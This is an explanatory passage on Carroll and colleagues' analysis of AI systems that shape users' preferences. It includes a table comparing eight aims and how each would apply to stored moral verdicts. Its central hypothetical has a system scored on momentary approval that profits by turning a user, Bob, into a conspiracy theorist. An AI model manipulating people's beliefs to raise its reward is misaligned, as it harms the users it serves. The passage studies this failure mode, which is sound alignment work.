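Their clearest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Suppose a system is scored at each step by what Bob wants at that moment. It loses 100 points for showing him the first theory, which he dislikes, but seeing it converts him, so the system gains 100 points for each later one. Over three steps it comes out 100 points ahead, so its best plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

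Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims. Five of them have close equivalents for a collection of moral verdicts.

| Whose preferences count | What happens to Bob | Equivalent for stored verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system converts him | Follow every new poll, including opinions the system has shaped |
| Bob's at the end | The system converts him, and he approves | Judge past changes by the latest poll alone |
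| Bob's at the start | The system leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he had started as one | Keep the first verdict for good |
| Those Bob would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | Follow opinion among people the system hasn't influenced |
| Every version of Bob must prefer the result to inaction | The system leaves him alone | Give only advice that old and new majorities both accept |

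None of the eight aims is safe in every case. A system that sticks to a person's first preferences can lock in a mistake, and it can still influence the person. Derek, another invented user, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy. The last aim in the table avoids harming any version of the person, but in many situations it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept much inaction or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

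They suggest that the framework could also cover a whole society's changing norms, but don't work out how. Unlike Bob, a society will include some people who have had little contact with the system. A maintainer could poll them separately and compare their answers with those of regular users. If only the users' opinions had changed, the system might be the cause, and the maintainer should hold off on changing the verdict. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who avoid chatbots differ from those who use them and still hear the same ideas second-hand from friends.

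Requiring every version to agree is also less restrictive for manners than in Bob's case. In the invented case about phoning a friend without texting first, most people considered the call acceptable in 2020 and most considered it rude in 2026. A system that couldn't tell whether the new opinion would last could suggest sending a text first, which both majorities would presumably accept.
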